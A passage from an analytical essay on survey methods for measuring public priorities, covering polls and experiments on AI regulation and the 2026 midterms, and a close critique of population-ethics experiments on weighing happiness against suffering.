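The simplest way to force a ranking is to allow only one answer. Since the 1930s, Gallup has asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Respondents answer in their own words, and Gallup sorts the answers into categories and reports the share for each.

Pew asked voters a similar question about what they most wanted congressional candidates to discuss, according to *JAV kadencijos vidurio rinkimai* in the Lithuanian newspaper Kauno diena. Economic issues came first with 29%, followed by ethics in government with 9%, so AI can't have had more than 9% if it was a separate category.

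Questions like these record only each person's top issue, so an issue that everybody ranks second scores zero, the same as one that everybody ranks last. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien also pointed out in 2005 that the word "problem" mixes how much people care about an issue with how badly it is going. People name the economy more often in a recession, although they may care about it just as much in a boom. For the same reason, they are less likely to name a danger from AI that has not yet materialised.

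*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey that used both ratings and a single choice. It covered 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025, drawn from RAND's American Life Panel. On a ten-point scale of importance, 78% gave at least a six to monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems, and 72% did the same for American leadership in AI. At least half of the respondents must therefore have rated both aims that highly.

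The researchers then asked whom respondents would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight necessary, and none of the above. The most common answer was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues interpret this answer as having no opinion, although people who wanted nobody to operate such systems could also have chosen it. Of the respondents who chose a substantive option, more than half chose one of the two kinds of partnership.

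They also estimated how the ratings predicted the choice. With "none of the above" as the baseline, each extra point for the importance of monitoring multiplied the odds of choosing a multinational partnership by about 1.23, and each extra point for American leadership multiplied them by about 1.18. But higher ratings for American leadership went with higher odds of choosing every option over "none of the above". The leadership result may therefore mainly reflect a difference between people with views on the subject and people without, rather than show that people who want their country to lead also want to share control.

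Sargent and colleagues treat the answers as preferences about oversight, but the question was about who should run the systems. Someone might trust a partnership of companies and universities to operate a powerful model and still want a government agency to inspect it.

### Choosing between packages

In a conjoint experiment, researchers break a policy into features, vary them at random, and ask respondents to choose between two complete proposals shown side by side. If proposals with a certain feature win more often, that feature must be attracting support, because it was assigned at random.

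Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran such an experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either innovation or people's safety against AI harms. Either governments or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply nationally or internationally. Each respondent judged nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, after reading about the benefits and risks in each area.

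Proposals that aimed at safety won 12 percentage points more often than proposals that aimed at innovation, or about 56% of the time against 44%. The gaps for government over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. The 12 points understate how often safety beat innovation directly, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim. In those pairs a safety proposal could only win against another safety proposal, which it did half the time. If p is its winning rate against innovation, then

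0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × p = 56%

which makes p about 60%. So when respondents had to choose, roughly six in ten choices went to safety and four in ten to innovation. This is a clear preference, but much less lopsided than the majorities of 80% or more that pollsters find when they ask about safety alone.

The study also shows the difference between approval and ranking within one sample. Besides choosing between proposals, respondents rated each one from 1 to 7. Even proposals with the less popular features averaged above the midpoint of 4, so someone who saw only the ratings could have reported public support for innovation-led regulation by technology firms.

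Respondents in all seven countries favoured safety over innovation, though in China the difference was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.072). American respondents had no clear preference between national and international rules, whereas multinational partnerships were popular in the RAND survey. These findings may be compatible, because the surveys asked about different things. RAND respondents who wanted American control could divide their choices among the government, private firms and a public-private partnership, so the multinational option could do well without a majority preferring it to national control.

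Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the major powers' approaches are out of line with what citizens want. Their evidence is stronger on the aim of regulation than on its level. It also covers only priorities within AI policy, because a conjoint experiment can rank only the features researchers include, and none of the proposals in this one took money from schools or raised taxes.

The average can also differ from what most people prefer. Suppose 60% of respondents slightly prefer safety to innovation but usually decide on other features, so they choose the safety proposal in only 60% of the pairs where the two aims differ. The other 40% always choose innovation. Safety then wins only 36% of these pairs (0.6 × 60%), although most people prefer it. Scott Abramson, Korhan Koçak and Asya Magazinnik explained in 2022 that conjoint averages give more weight to people who care intensely about a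 feature. That may be desirable, but a feature's winning rate therefore doesn't measure how many people prefer it.

### Asking what people would pay

Economists use a survey method called contingent valuation to estimate what people would pay for things that have no market price, such as clean air or the survival of a species. Respondents read about a programme and how they would pay for it, usually through a tax. They then either name the most they would pay or vote for or against the programme at a stated price, which the researchers vary between respondents. If 70% vote yes at $10, 50% at $50 and 30% at $100, the median willingness to pay is $50. Because the answers are in dollars, researchers can compare very different aims on one scale, which they can't do with importance ratings. However, a rich person can offer more than a poor one who cares just as much, and respondents don't actually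 have to pay.

A more basic difficulty is that the amount people say they would pay for a benefit can fail to reflect its size, which researchers call scope insensitivity. In a study published in 1993, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what their households would pay for a programme to keep migratory birds from dying in uncovered ponds of waste oil. One group read that the programme would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The third group said they would pay only a tenth more than the first to save a hundred times as many birds, so the implied value of a bird fell from 4 cents to less than a twentieth of a cent.

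Some flattening would be reasonable, because people may care less about each additional bird once many are safe. Critics of the study also noted that the questionnaire described the deaths as shares of the bird population, from "much less than 1%" to "about 2%", which may all have sounded small. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues proposed that respondents picture a single bird soaked in oil and name an amount that expresses how they feel about that picture.

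The dispute involved large sums of money. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, surveys of this kind could affect how much Exxon owed for damage to places that most Americans would never visit. Exxon funded research critical of these surveys, including the bird study. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) convened a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. In 1993 the panel reported that well-run surveys could be reliable enough to be a starting point for assessing damages in court. It recommended interviewing people in person, asking them how they would vote at a stated price, and reminding them what else the money could buy. It also called for tests of whether answers responded to scope.

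Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman rejected this view in 1994. They argued that the surveys measure something other than preferences, such as the good feeling of supporting a cause or an opinion about what would be good for the country. One of their tests was whether the answers added up. The amount people will pay to protect one wilderness, plus the amount they will pay to protect a second once the first is safe, should equal the amount they will pay to protect both together. In the studies they cited, the amounts didn't match. On their account, better interviewing can't solve the problem because respondents have no valuation to uncover.

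The panel's defenders could reply that the worst results came from poor questionnaires. In most of the scope tests that Richard Carson reviewed in 1997, people would pay more for a larger benefit. But if respondents offer only 10% extra for a hundred times the benefit, they pass a test for any effect of scope but give almost no guidance on how to rank a large programme against a small one. Even if Diamond and Hausman are right, the answers are evidence that people care about birds, but a government can't use them to decide how much to spend on birds.

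### Giving respondents a budget of votes

Another method gives every respondent the same fixed budget to divide among issues. In quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl and others developed, the credits needed for an issue equal the square of the number of votes cast on it. With 100 credits, a respondent could cast ten votes on one issue, or eight on healthcare (64 credits) and six on AI (36 credits). She can also use credits to vote against a proposal.

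Because the total cost is the square of the number of votes, each further vote on an issue costs more than the last. The first costs 1 credit, the second 3 and the third 5. If every vote cost 1 credit, someone who cared a little more about healthcare than anything else might spend her whole budget on it. Because the cost rises, she has a reason to spread her votes roughly in proportion to how much she cares about each issue. Adding up everyone's votes then gives a ranking with some measure of how strongly people care.

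David Quarfoot and colleagues compared quadratic voting with ordinary rating scales in 2017. Respondents using the scales often chose the most extreme answers, while those given a budget of votes answered more moderately. In a 2021 experiment, Ti-Chung Cheng and colleagues found that people's quadratic votes matched their donations to charities better than their ratings did. So quadratic voting seems to partly reflect what people will give up.

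The results still depend on which issues the pollster lists. If a list contains four issues about AI and one about health, AI may receive more credits in total because people have more AI issues to spend them on. And because everyone has the same budget, someone who cares passionately about every issue can vote the same way as someone who is mildly interested in all of them. The results show how each person ranks the issues, but comparing how strongly different people feel requires a further assumption.

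### How much AI mattered in the midterms

Salience is how important people think an issue is relative to other issues. Pollsters measured the salience of AI in several ways around the November 2026 congressional elections and got very different results.

Pew Research Center's *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (2026) reports a survey of 3,917 registered voters conducted between 28 September and 4 October. AI ranked 11th of the 16 issues, and 54% of supporters of Democratic candidates called it very important, compared with 34% of supporters of Republican candidates. The AP Voter Poll covered more than 100,000 voters, according to Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026). Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) says that after the election, Brent Buchanan of the Republican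 polling firm Cygnal reported the lowest figure.

| Reported by | How respondents described AI | AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Very important to their vote | 44% | Economy, 84% |
| EconoTimes, from AP-NORC | Among the most important issues in their vote | 35% | Economy, 85% |
| Boston 25 News, from the AP Voter Poll | A crucial factor in their vote | About 25% | High prices, about 50% |
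| Mills, from Cygnal | What drove their vote | 1% | AI was the lowest option |

The surveys covered different people at different times, but the share falls as the wording becomes more demanding. AI looks more prominent when the standard is looser. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue.

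The 1% probably understates how much AI affected votes, because some voters may report a concern about AI under another issue. A voter who fears losing her job to software may answer "the economy", and one who blames a data centre for his electricity bill may answer "the cost of living". Even so, AI does not rank near the top in any of these surveys. Campaigners can say that many voters cared about AI, but not that it was voters' top priority.

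### Does low salience weaken a mandate?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that when the public ranks an issue low, policy is decided by elites and institutions rather than by a popular mandate. They work for campaigning organisations, and they propose making AI more salient by talking about jobs and children. In their test of messages on 1,063 people, those themes did best and existential risk did worst.

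Politicians may not be entitled to ignore an opinion even if doing so wouldn't lose them votes. Few people would name lift safety as the reason for their vote, but most would object if the government stopped inspecting lifts. An opinion can be firm and widely shared without deciding anyone's vote, so low salience alone doesn't refute a claim that the public wants AI regulated.

Low salience is a bigger problem for claims based on the election. If AI decided few votes, the Democratic victory is weak evidence that voters chose the party to rein in AI companies. Low salience is also direct evidence against the claim that the public wants AI put ahead of other aims.

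How much this matters depends on what a policy would displace. Requiring companies to report accidents would take little from healthcare or wages, so a government could do it without ranking AI above either. A pause could displace more, since voters put the economy first and Boston 25 News describes the AI boom as the major driver of economic growth. Someone who supports a pause when asked about it alone might stop supporting it if it meant a recession. The polls that found between 48% and 64% in favour don't show how many people would.

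Salience is still an imperfect guide to priorities. Someone can care more about healthcare than about AI and still want the next million dollars to go to AI, because healthcare already receives far more. Salience also depends on what candidates and news organisations choose to talk about. If a mandate required high salience, they could prevent one by not discussing an issue.

The votes on data centres show that people can take a side on an issue without making it a priority. Mills reports that voters approved 27 local measures against data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. In the same election, 1% of Cygnal's respondents said AI drove their vote. Voters decided each measure separately, so they didn't have to rank it against the price of food. Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser who worked on Democratic campaigns, was wary of treating such opposition as a national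 mandate, because some parts of the country want the investment.

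## What people say about happiness, suffering and population size

The evidence behind Vinding's argument for preventing vast suffering comes from surveys about imaginary worlds. Participants judged how many happy people it takes to make up for unhappy ones, and whether a larger population is better than a smaller one. Pollsters, by contrast, ask about AI policies that a government could adopt soon.

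Most of this evidence comes from nine experiments by Caviola and colleagues. They recruited Americans through websites where people do short paid tasks, using Amazon Mechanical Turk for eight experiments and Prolific for the other. Each participant received between 35 and 45 cents. The abstract gives a total of 5,776 participants, but the numbers recruited for the nine experiments add up to 4,776. The researchers analysed answers from 4,191 of them, after excluding people who failed attention checks or did not accept a scenario's assumptions. Effective Altruism Funds and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on s-risks and employed one of the researchers, funded the work.

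The questions were mostly about which world is better, not what anyone should do. Philosophers call judgements about which world is better axiological. People can judge one world better than another and still think it would be wrong to create the better one.

### How many happy people it takes

In Study 1a, participants imagined a world of 1,000 people in which some always felt as if they were falling in love and the rest always felt as if they were being tortured. Participants said what percentage would have to be happy for the world to be positive overall, meaning that it would be better for it to exist than not. The average answer was 76%. A second group imagined that everyone in the world had both feelings in turn, and said what percentage of the time people would have to be happy. Their average answer was 75%.

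These percentages imply a weight for suffering. If happiness and suffering balance when a share h of a world's people are happy, one unhappy life counts for as much as h/(1 − h) happy ones. An answer of 75% means that one unhappy life counts for as much as three happy ones (0.75/0.25 = 3). Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally should answer 50%, or 51% if happiness must outweigh suffering.

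Participants may have thought that torture is more intense than falling in love. In Study 1b the researchers therefore used a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the best bliss imaginable) and varied how strong the feelings were. The average share of happy people that participants required was as follows.

| | Extreme suffering | Mild suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme happiness | 72% | 62% |
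| Mild happiness | 82% | 65% |

In Study 1c, participants read that happiness and suffering were equally intense, so that anyone who had an hour of each would consider the two hours neutral overall. The average fell to 62% for the share of people and 60% for the share of time, which implies that participants gave suffering about 1.5 or 1.6 times as much weight as happiness. Caviola and colleagues conclude that people think suffering is worse than happiness is good, and don't just imagine it as more intense.

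The statement about equal intensity explains only part of the fall from 75% to about 61%, because Study 1c also replaced extreme feelings with mild ones. The closest comparison is the group in Study 1b that considered mild happiness and mild suffering. Its average was 65%, so the statement lowered the average by only about three points. It had a larger effect on how many people weighed happiness and suffering equally. The share answering 50% or 51% rose from 20% to 37%, and 51% was the most common answer.

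The researchers used mild feelings because they thought participants would find it easier to imagine mild happiness and suffering as equally intense. So none of the experiments shows what people think when extreme suffering and extreme happiness are explicitly equally intense, although Vinding's argument is about extreme suffering.

### Adding one person

Studies 2a and 2b were about changing a population. In Study 2a, participants imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neutral, at 0 on the scale. They then rated how much better or worse the world would become if one more person were added, at either +100 or −100. Ratings ran from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (much better).

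Adding the happy person scored 5.06 on average, 1.06 points above the midpoint, and adding the unhappy person scored 3.08, 0.92 points below it. Caviola and colleagues had expected the unhappy person to count for more, but the difference between these two distances was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.22).

A non-significant result can mean that an experiment was too small to detect a real difference. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 points more weight on the happy person to about 0.1 points more on the unhappy person. Study 2a is therefore fairly good evidence that people don't give suffering much extra weight, at least on this scale. But a seven-point scale is cruder than a percentage, so participants could have given equally strong ratings without thinking the two lives equally important.

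Study 2b had a similar result with 369 new participants, each of whom rated either a happy or an unhappy addition.

| World before the addition | One happy person | One unhappy person |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.64 | 2.38 |
| 10 billion neutral people | 4.74 | 3.14 |

The empty world matters because participants can't have been thinking of how a newcomer would affect other people. They also gave stronger ratings in both directions for the empty world. Totalism does not explain this, because one extra person changes total welfare by the same amount in either world. Average welfare changes much more in the empty world, where the newcomer is the entire population.

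### Larger and smaller civilisations

The experiment Vinding relies on most is Study 3a, in which 789 participants compared pairs of civilisations that would last for millions of years and differed only in size, one being ten times as large as the other. One group considered civilisations where everybody was happy, and another considered ones where everybody was unhappy. The researchers told participants that there would be many Earth-like planets and no overpopulation, but did not say whether other humans existed elsewhere. Afterwards, both groups made the same comparisons for civilisations of people with neutral lives.

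In the table, 1 means a strong preference for the smaller civilisation, 4 means no preference and 7 means a strong preference for the larger one. The first three rows are the published averages. The last two come from subtracting the neutral row from the other published rows.

| | 1,000 or 10,000 | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
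| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Happy minus neutral | +0.47 | +0.35 | +0.23 |
| Unhappy minus neutral | −1.61 | −1.42 | −1.16 |

Participants preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but they slightly preferred 1 billion happy people to 10 billion. Their preference for fewer unhappy people grew as the populations got larger. Caviola and colleagues call this pattern asymmetric scope sensitivity, meaning that people respond more to the size of an unhappy population than to that of a happy one.

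The reversal for happy people is statistically significant but small. The average of 3.71 is 0.29 points below the midpoint, and individual answers had a standard deviation of 1.99, so the effect size is about 0.14 standard deviations. The effect size for unhappy people at the same population sizes is more than 1.1. On average, people were close to indifferent between 1 billion and 10 billion happy people, but firmly against having 10 billion unhappy people instead of 1 billion.

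Participants also moved towards the smaller civilisation when everybody's life was neutral, which suggests that some of the trend comes from a dislike of huge populations as such. Several mentioned overcrowding in their comments, even though they had accepted that there would be none. Once the neutral ratings are subtracted, the preference for more happy people shrinks with population size but doesn't reverse, and the aversion to more unhappy people weakens rather than grows.

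This subtraction is rough because it treats every step on the scale as equal, and because the unhappy ratings were already low and had less room to fall. Caviola and colleagues controlled for the neutral ratings and found that unhappy numbers still mattered more than happy ones. But they used each person's average over all three sizes, which can't show whether a dislike of crowds explains the trend from one size to the next. So the evidence for an asymmetry is stronger than the evidence that it grows with population, which weakens Vinding's extrapolation to astronomical numbers.

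Participants also named the ideal size for each civilisation. The median was 1.5 million for the happy one and 100 for the unhappy one. Anyone who wanted only to minimise suffering would have answered zero for the unhappy civilisation. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may have valued humanity's survival for its own sake.

### Averages against totals

In Study 3a, the two civilisations in each pair had the same average happiness. In Study 3b, the researchers kept total happiness the same and varied the average. For example, 4,000 people at +60 and 6,000 people at +40 both have a total of 240,000. Participants clearly preferred the smaller, happier civilisation (average rating 2.28, where 4 means no preference). When both civilisations were unhappy, participants preferred 6,000 people at −40 to 4,000 people at −60 about as strongly.

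In Study 3c, participants compared a small civilisation with higher average happiness to a larger one with higher total happiness. They tended to prefer 100,000 people at +90 to 1,000 people at +100, and were roughly indifferent when the 100,000 were at +70. But they preferred the 1,000 even to a billion people at +50. When both civilisations were unhappy, participants were on average indifferent between 1,000 people at −100 and a billion people at −50, although the billion suffer 500,000 times as much in total.

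These answers can't all be defended by saying that the intensity of suffering matters more than the number of people who suffer. On that view, it may be worse for 1,000 people to be tortured than for a larger number to be moderately miserable. But in Study 3d, participants compared 1,000 people at −100 with a population containing the same 1,000 people and another 1,000 at −90, −50 or −10. The extra people improve the average, but they make nobody better off and add a great deal of suffering.

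Participants preferred the larger population in all three cases. Half of the participants were told to follow their first reaction, and the other half were told to think long and hard. In the table, 1 is a strict averagist's answer and 7 is a strict totalist's.

| Level of the extra 1,000 people | First reaction | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 2.27 | 2.46 |
| −50 | 2.61 | 2.98 |
| −90 | 3.30 | 3.65 |
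| +10 | 2.71 | 3.39 |
| +50 | 3.11 | 3.86 |
| +90 | 4.17 | 4.48 |

The positive rows come from a happy version of the question, in which the original 1,000 people were at +100. Across both versions, reflection moved answers towards totalism, but for unhappy populations the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Even people who had tried to think hard tended to favour adding 1,000 people close to the worst suffering imaginable if the existing people were suffering slightly more. They received no new information and did not discuss the question with anyone.

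The same participants rejected this conclusion when the researchers put it in general terms. On average, they said it would be bad for new unhappy people to come into existence, even if those people were less unhappy than the current average. In the unhappy condition, 35% of participants took the totalist side on the general question and the averagist side on the concrete comparisons. Caviola and colleagues think that when people compare two whole populations, they judge each by its average and don't notice what that implies about the extra lives.

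### Results that point in different directions

Participants gave suffering more weight than happiness in Studies 1a–c and 3a, but not in Studies 2a–b. Caviola and colleagues suggest this may be because participants judged a finished population in the first set of studies and a change to a population in the second. If that is right, it is unclear which kind of judgement a representative government should follow. Judging a future with vast suffering means judging a finished population, but policies on AI or space settlement would change who comes to exist.

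People's tendency to judge populations by their average happiness is a more serious difficulty for Vinding's argument, because averagists don't care about population size. An averagist would not want a government to turn a happy world into a miserable one, but she would be indifferent between a miserable world of a billion people and an equally miserable world of a trillion. She would also approve of adding suffering people to a world if they suffered less than its average. In Study 3d, the tendency to judge by averages was stronger for unhappy populations than for happy ones.

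Averagism also gives little reason to prevent an s-risk in a mostly happy future. Suppose a future contains 100 trillion people, and 1% of them live in constant misery. That is a trillion people, many more than have ever lived, but they would hardly lower average happiness. The asymmetry from Studies 1a–c wouldn't rule this future out either. The average participant in Study 1a required only three happy people for every miserable one, and this future has 99, so someone who gives suffering three times the weight of happiness could still think it well worth having.

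Caviola and colleagues draw a tentative implication from their results that is quite different from Vinding's. Because answers became more totalist when people reflected, they suggest that many people might support the view that vast numbers of happy people would be extremely desirable and vast numbers of unhappy people extremely undesirable. That view would give a reason to prevent both human extinction and vast suffering. But they say it is too early to draw practical ethical conclusions.

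### The Unjournal evaluations

The Unjournal, an organisation that pays experts to evaluate research in public, commissioned two evaluations of the paper, one by Stijn Bruers, who works on welfare economics and ethics, and one by an anonymous economist who runs experiments. David Reinstein, who summarised both for the Unjournal, considered the paper a strong start that needed follow-up before anyone could be reasonably confident about the general population's intuitions.

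Bruers rated the paper highly but objected that participants in Studies 1a–c were asked only when a world becomes positive. He proposed also asking when it becomes negative. Suppose someone requires 62% of people to be happy before she calls a world positive. If she gives suffering more weight, she should call the world negative as soon as slightly more than 38% are unhappy. If she instead weighs happiness and suffering equally but wants a clear margin before judging either way, she might not call it negative until 62% are unhappy. Her answer to the original question is the same in both cases, so the published results don't show which view participants held.

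If Bruers is right, participants gave happiness and suffering equal weight throughout, and the conflict with Studies 2a–b disappears. A fixed margin would not explain why people required more happiness when both feelings were extreme (72%) than when both were mild (65%), but they may want a larger margin when more is at stake. Nobody appears to have asked the reversed question, although a survey would be cheap to run.

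The anonymous evaluator was more sceptical, and questioned whether the answers were moral intuitions or random behaviour by people forced into a utilitarian framework. In Study 3b, only 47% of participants recognised that the two civilisations had the same total, and only 35% in the happy condition and 26% in the unhappy condition could calculate the first civilisation's total. Caviola and colleagues had anticipated this worry and repeated the analysis with only the participants who answered every such question correctly. The preference for higher averages remained, so poor arithmetic doesn't fully explain it. Study 3a needed no arithmetic, so the objection applies less to it.

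The same evaluator doubted that choices between populations mean anything, because participants had never made such a choice, had no financial reason to answer carefully, and may have reported what they thought was socially appropriate. The evaluator accepted that these problems would affect every version of an experiment alike, so differences between versions could still be informative. By that standard, the symmetry in Studies 2a–b and the effect of population size in Study 3a are more reliable than the 75% figure and the reversal at 10 billion, which depend on comparing an answer with a fixed midpoint.

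Caviola and colleagues have a partial reply. In Study 2b, participants could answer that the question didn't make sense to them or that they didn't know, and fewer than 2% did. This shows that people were willing to answer, but they may have expressed non-attitudes, meaning views they formed only when they saw the question.

Requiring participants to accept a scenario's assumptions also excluded some people who might have disagreed with the researchers. In Study 3d, 67 of the 613 recruits did not accept that lives below zero on the scale are not worth living. They may have misread the scale, or thought a life can be worth living even if it contains more suffering than happiness. Caviola and colleagues make a similar point in their limitations, citing Vincent van Gogh, whose achievements may have made an unhappy life worthwhile. Restoring the excluded participants did not change the pattern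 of results.

Despite these criticisms, the anonymous evaluator found the experiments well designed and, in the abstract of the Unjournal's *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025), credited them with showing how ordinary people resist judging a population's welfare by arithmetic alone. That would be a finding about public opinion, but it would not establish which aim a government should put first.

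### Other evidence for a focus on suffering

The largest survey that Vinding cites is an online questionnaire about the future of AI, which accompanied a book by Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) gives the answers of the first 14,866 people to take it. Vinding reports that about a third ranked "minimizing suffering" highest among the aims a future civilisation should strive for, more than chose any other aim.

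Anyone could fill in the questionnaire, and readers of a book on superintelligence are an unusual group, however many respond. Tegmark published the results on the same page as the invitation to take part, so later respondents could see what others had said. Even if the results are taken at face value, about two-thirds of respondents ranked an aim other than "minimizing suffering" first. Those who chose it may have been thinking of curing diseases or ending poverty rather than enormous populations.

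Vinding's second survey asked 99 people on Mechanical Turk how many happy years they would want in return for one minute of extreme suffering. About 45% said that no number would be enough. If the sample were random, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points. The question was about respondents' own lives, so it doesn't show how they would weigh one person's misery against another's happiness. The result also contrasts sharply with Study 1a, where participants on average thought life worth having if it felt like torture for a quarter of the time.

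His third piece of evidence is a pilot study by Caviola and colleagues with 172 participants. In one question, participants imagined a button that would create a world with 10 people who generally suffered and some number who were generally happy. The median participant would press it only if there were at least 1,000 happy people, or 100 for each person who suffered. The future with 99 happy people for each miserable one would fall just short of that ratio.

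The pilot asked what people would do, which probably explains much of the gap between 100 to 1 and 3 to 1. Its suffering was milder than the torture in Study 1a, so greater intensity can't explain the gap. Caviola and colleagues say that participants required more happiness when the question involved pressing a button, but that framing may explain part of the difference. They describe an even smaller 2001 experiment by the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, in which all 14 participants refused to press a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten other people a minute of similarly intense pleasure. All but one said that no number of beneficiaries would change their minds.

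People might be reluctant to press such a button because they believe it is wrong to harm some people to benefit others. Someone who believes this could object to creating a world with miserable people in it without putting preventing vast suffering ahead of other aims. The pilot is therefore better evidence against recklessly creating new populations than for a general priority on preventing vast suffering.

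Two similar experiments gave weights on suffering that differ enough to decide whether the world's happiness outweighs its suffering. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* (Contestabile, 2022) applies the results of Studies 1a–c to the Gallup World Poll, in which people rate their lives from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best possible). It counts scores below 5 as suffering and weights them from 1.5 just below the midpoint to 3 at the bottom. On these assumptions, suffering makes up 58.6% of the total. With equal weights for happiness and suffering, it would be about 40%. If every score below 5 had the weight of roughly 1.5 from Study 1c, suffering and happiness would balance almost exactly.

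Experiments by the economist Dean Spears on similar questions had mixed results. *Making people happy or making happy people?* (Spears, 2017) reported that many participants thought a larger population living good lives could be better if average well-being fell little or not at all. In one experiment, participants ranked populations of "10 billion" and "many more" people. According to Caviola and colleagues, 69% preferred the smaller population when lives were bad, but only 35% preferred the larger one when lives were good, and 46% when they were excellent. This resembles the asymmetry in Study 3a, though worries about overpopulation probably also affected these answers.

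In a later experiment, participants considered a couple deciding whether to have another child, and said whether it mattered morally that the child's life would be full of happiness, or full of suffering. Nearly 75% said that both would matter, and only 15% thought that only the prospect of suffering mattered. Spears (2020), in *The Asymmetry of population ethics*, also found that more reflective participants were more likely to count a good life as relevant. Aaron questioned the details of the first finding, and Spears (2022), in *Reply to Aaron*, responded that the second remained unchallenged. The experiment is evidence against the view that only suffering matters, but it leaves open whether suffering matters more than happiness, because participants didn't say how much weight each prospect should have.

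### Replications and other countries

Caviola and colleagues repeated some of their own findings, including the symmetry in Study 2a, but these findings lack independent confirmation. Reinstein looked for follow-up work on the paper and found none. He recommended repeating the experiments with samples from around the world and with different wordings. The anonymous evaluator wanted Study 2a repeated in many countries, to test whether people more often consider an extra neutral life a benefit where living conditions are good.

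The American samples may not represent even the United States. In Study 1a, women required 78% of people to be happy and men 72%, and liberals required more than conservatives. A different mix of participants would therefore have produced a different average. Contestabile notes that Mechanical Turk users tend to be younger and better educated than the general population. He argues that people in comfortable circumstances may underestimate suffering, in which case the true asymmetry would be larger. This is possible, but testing it would require new samples.

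In a British study of health preferences, *Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics*, Allanson and Robson (2024) asked 115 adults to divide scarce resources between two groups. Their choices determined how healthy people in each group would be, and whether some of them would exist at all. The researchers found that 98.7% were averse to inequality and gave priority to the worst-off, even when this reduced total health. In a conference version of the work, they classed 54.8% as maximising total rather than average welfare. The British participants therefore seem less drawn to averages than the Americans in Study 3d, but the sample was very small, and participants had a budget to allocate and real illnesses to consider. Their concern for the worst-off is closer to ordinary health policy than to a view about civilisations of 10 billion people.

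## How many answers become one public view

An aggregation rule turns many individual answers into one collective answer. Counting how many people gave each answer and averaging the answers are two such rules, and they can produce different public views from the same answers.

For example, in Study 1c, Caviola and colleagues asked how much happiness it takes to outweigh equally intense suffering. The average answer, about 61% happy, gives suffering extra weight, but the most common answer, 51%, gives the two about equal weight. A campaigner could accurately quote either figure.

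### Mean, median and mode

The mean, which most people call the average, is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people. The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order from lowest to highest, and the mode is the most common answer.

In Study 1c the mean falls between two groups. Since 37% of participants answered 50 or 51, the other 63% must have averaged about 67, or roughly two happy people for every unhappy one. Caviola and colleagues say that the median was above 50, but they don't report the exact figure or how many people answered below 50. Most participants probably gave suffering extra weight, but the published numbers don't prove it.

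The anonymous economist who evaluated the study, quoted by Reinstein, called it a statistical fallacy to report such averages as what "people believe". If participants hold different moral positions, the average may not match the position of any of them.

Averaging can improve accuracy when people are estimating the same fact. In 1906 the scientist Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of an ox's weight from a competition at a livestock fair. Their mean was within about a pound of the true weight because the individual errors largely cancelled out. If there is a fact about how bad suffering is, the mean in Study 1c might likewise be closer to it than most of the individual answers. But if participants have different values, there are no errors to cancel, and the mean is a compromise that none of them proposed.

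Galton preferred the median for group decisions, because a mean gives "cranks" voting power in proportion to their crankiness. Suppose nine people want two happy people for every unhappy one, and a tenth person wants 1,000. The mean is about 102 to 1, but the median is 2 to 1.

The pilot study's 100 to 1 ratio is a median, although Vinding's essay for the Center for Reducing Suffering reports it as what people thought "on average". A few extreme answers therefore could not have produced it.

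A mean also depends on the scale. If one person answers 50% and another answers 99%, the mean is 74.5%, or about three happy people for every unhappy one. Converting the answers to ratios first gives 1 to 1 and 99 to 1, with a mean of 50 to 1. And a mean can't include people who say no number would be enough, as about 45% did in the survey about a minute of extreme suffering.

### When the average and the majority differ

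Vinding's argument relies on the average ratings in Study 3a, including the 3.71 out of 7 that slightly favoured 1 billion happy people over 10 billion. This average doesn't show that most participants preferred the smaller civilisation, because a minority with strong views can outweigh a majority with mild ones, as in a conjoint experiment. If 60 people out of 100 mildly favoured the larger civilisation by answering 5, and the other 40 averaged 1.8, the average would also be about 3.7.

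The standard deviation of 1.99 also shows that participants weren't all close to indifferent. If everybody had answered 3, 4 or 5, it could not have been higher than 1.

The result for unhappy people is more certain. The average at the same population sizes was 2.32. If half the participants had answered 4 or higher, the average would have been at least 2.5, so a majority must have preferred the smaller unhappy civilisation.

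Vinding suggests that most people give considerably more weight to preventing worst-case outcomes than to creating a very large happy population. No participant in Study 3a made that comparison. Each person rated either happy civilisations or unhappy ones, so the asymmetry is a difference between the averages of two groups. It may also hold for most individuals, but researchers would have to ask the same people both questions to find out.

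### Majority votes between pairs

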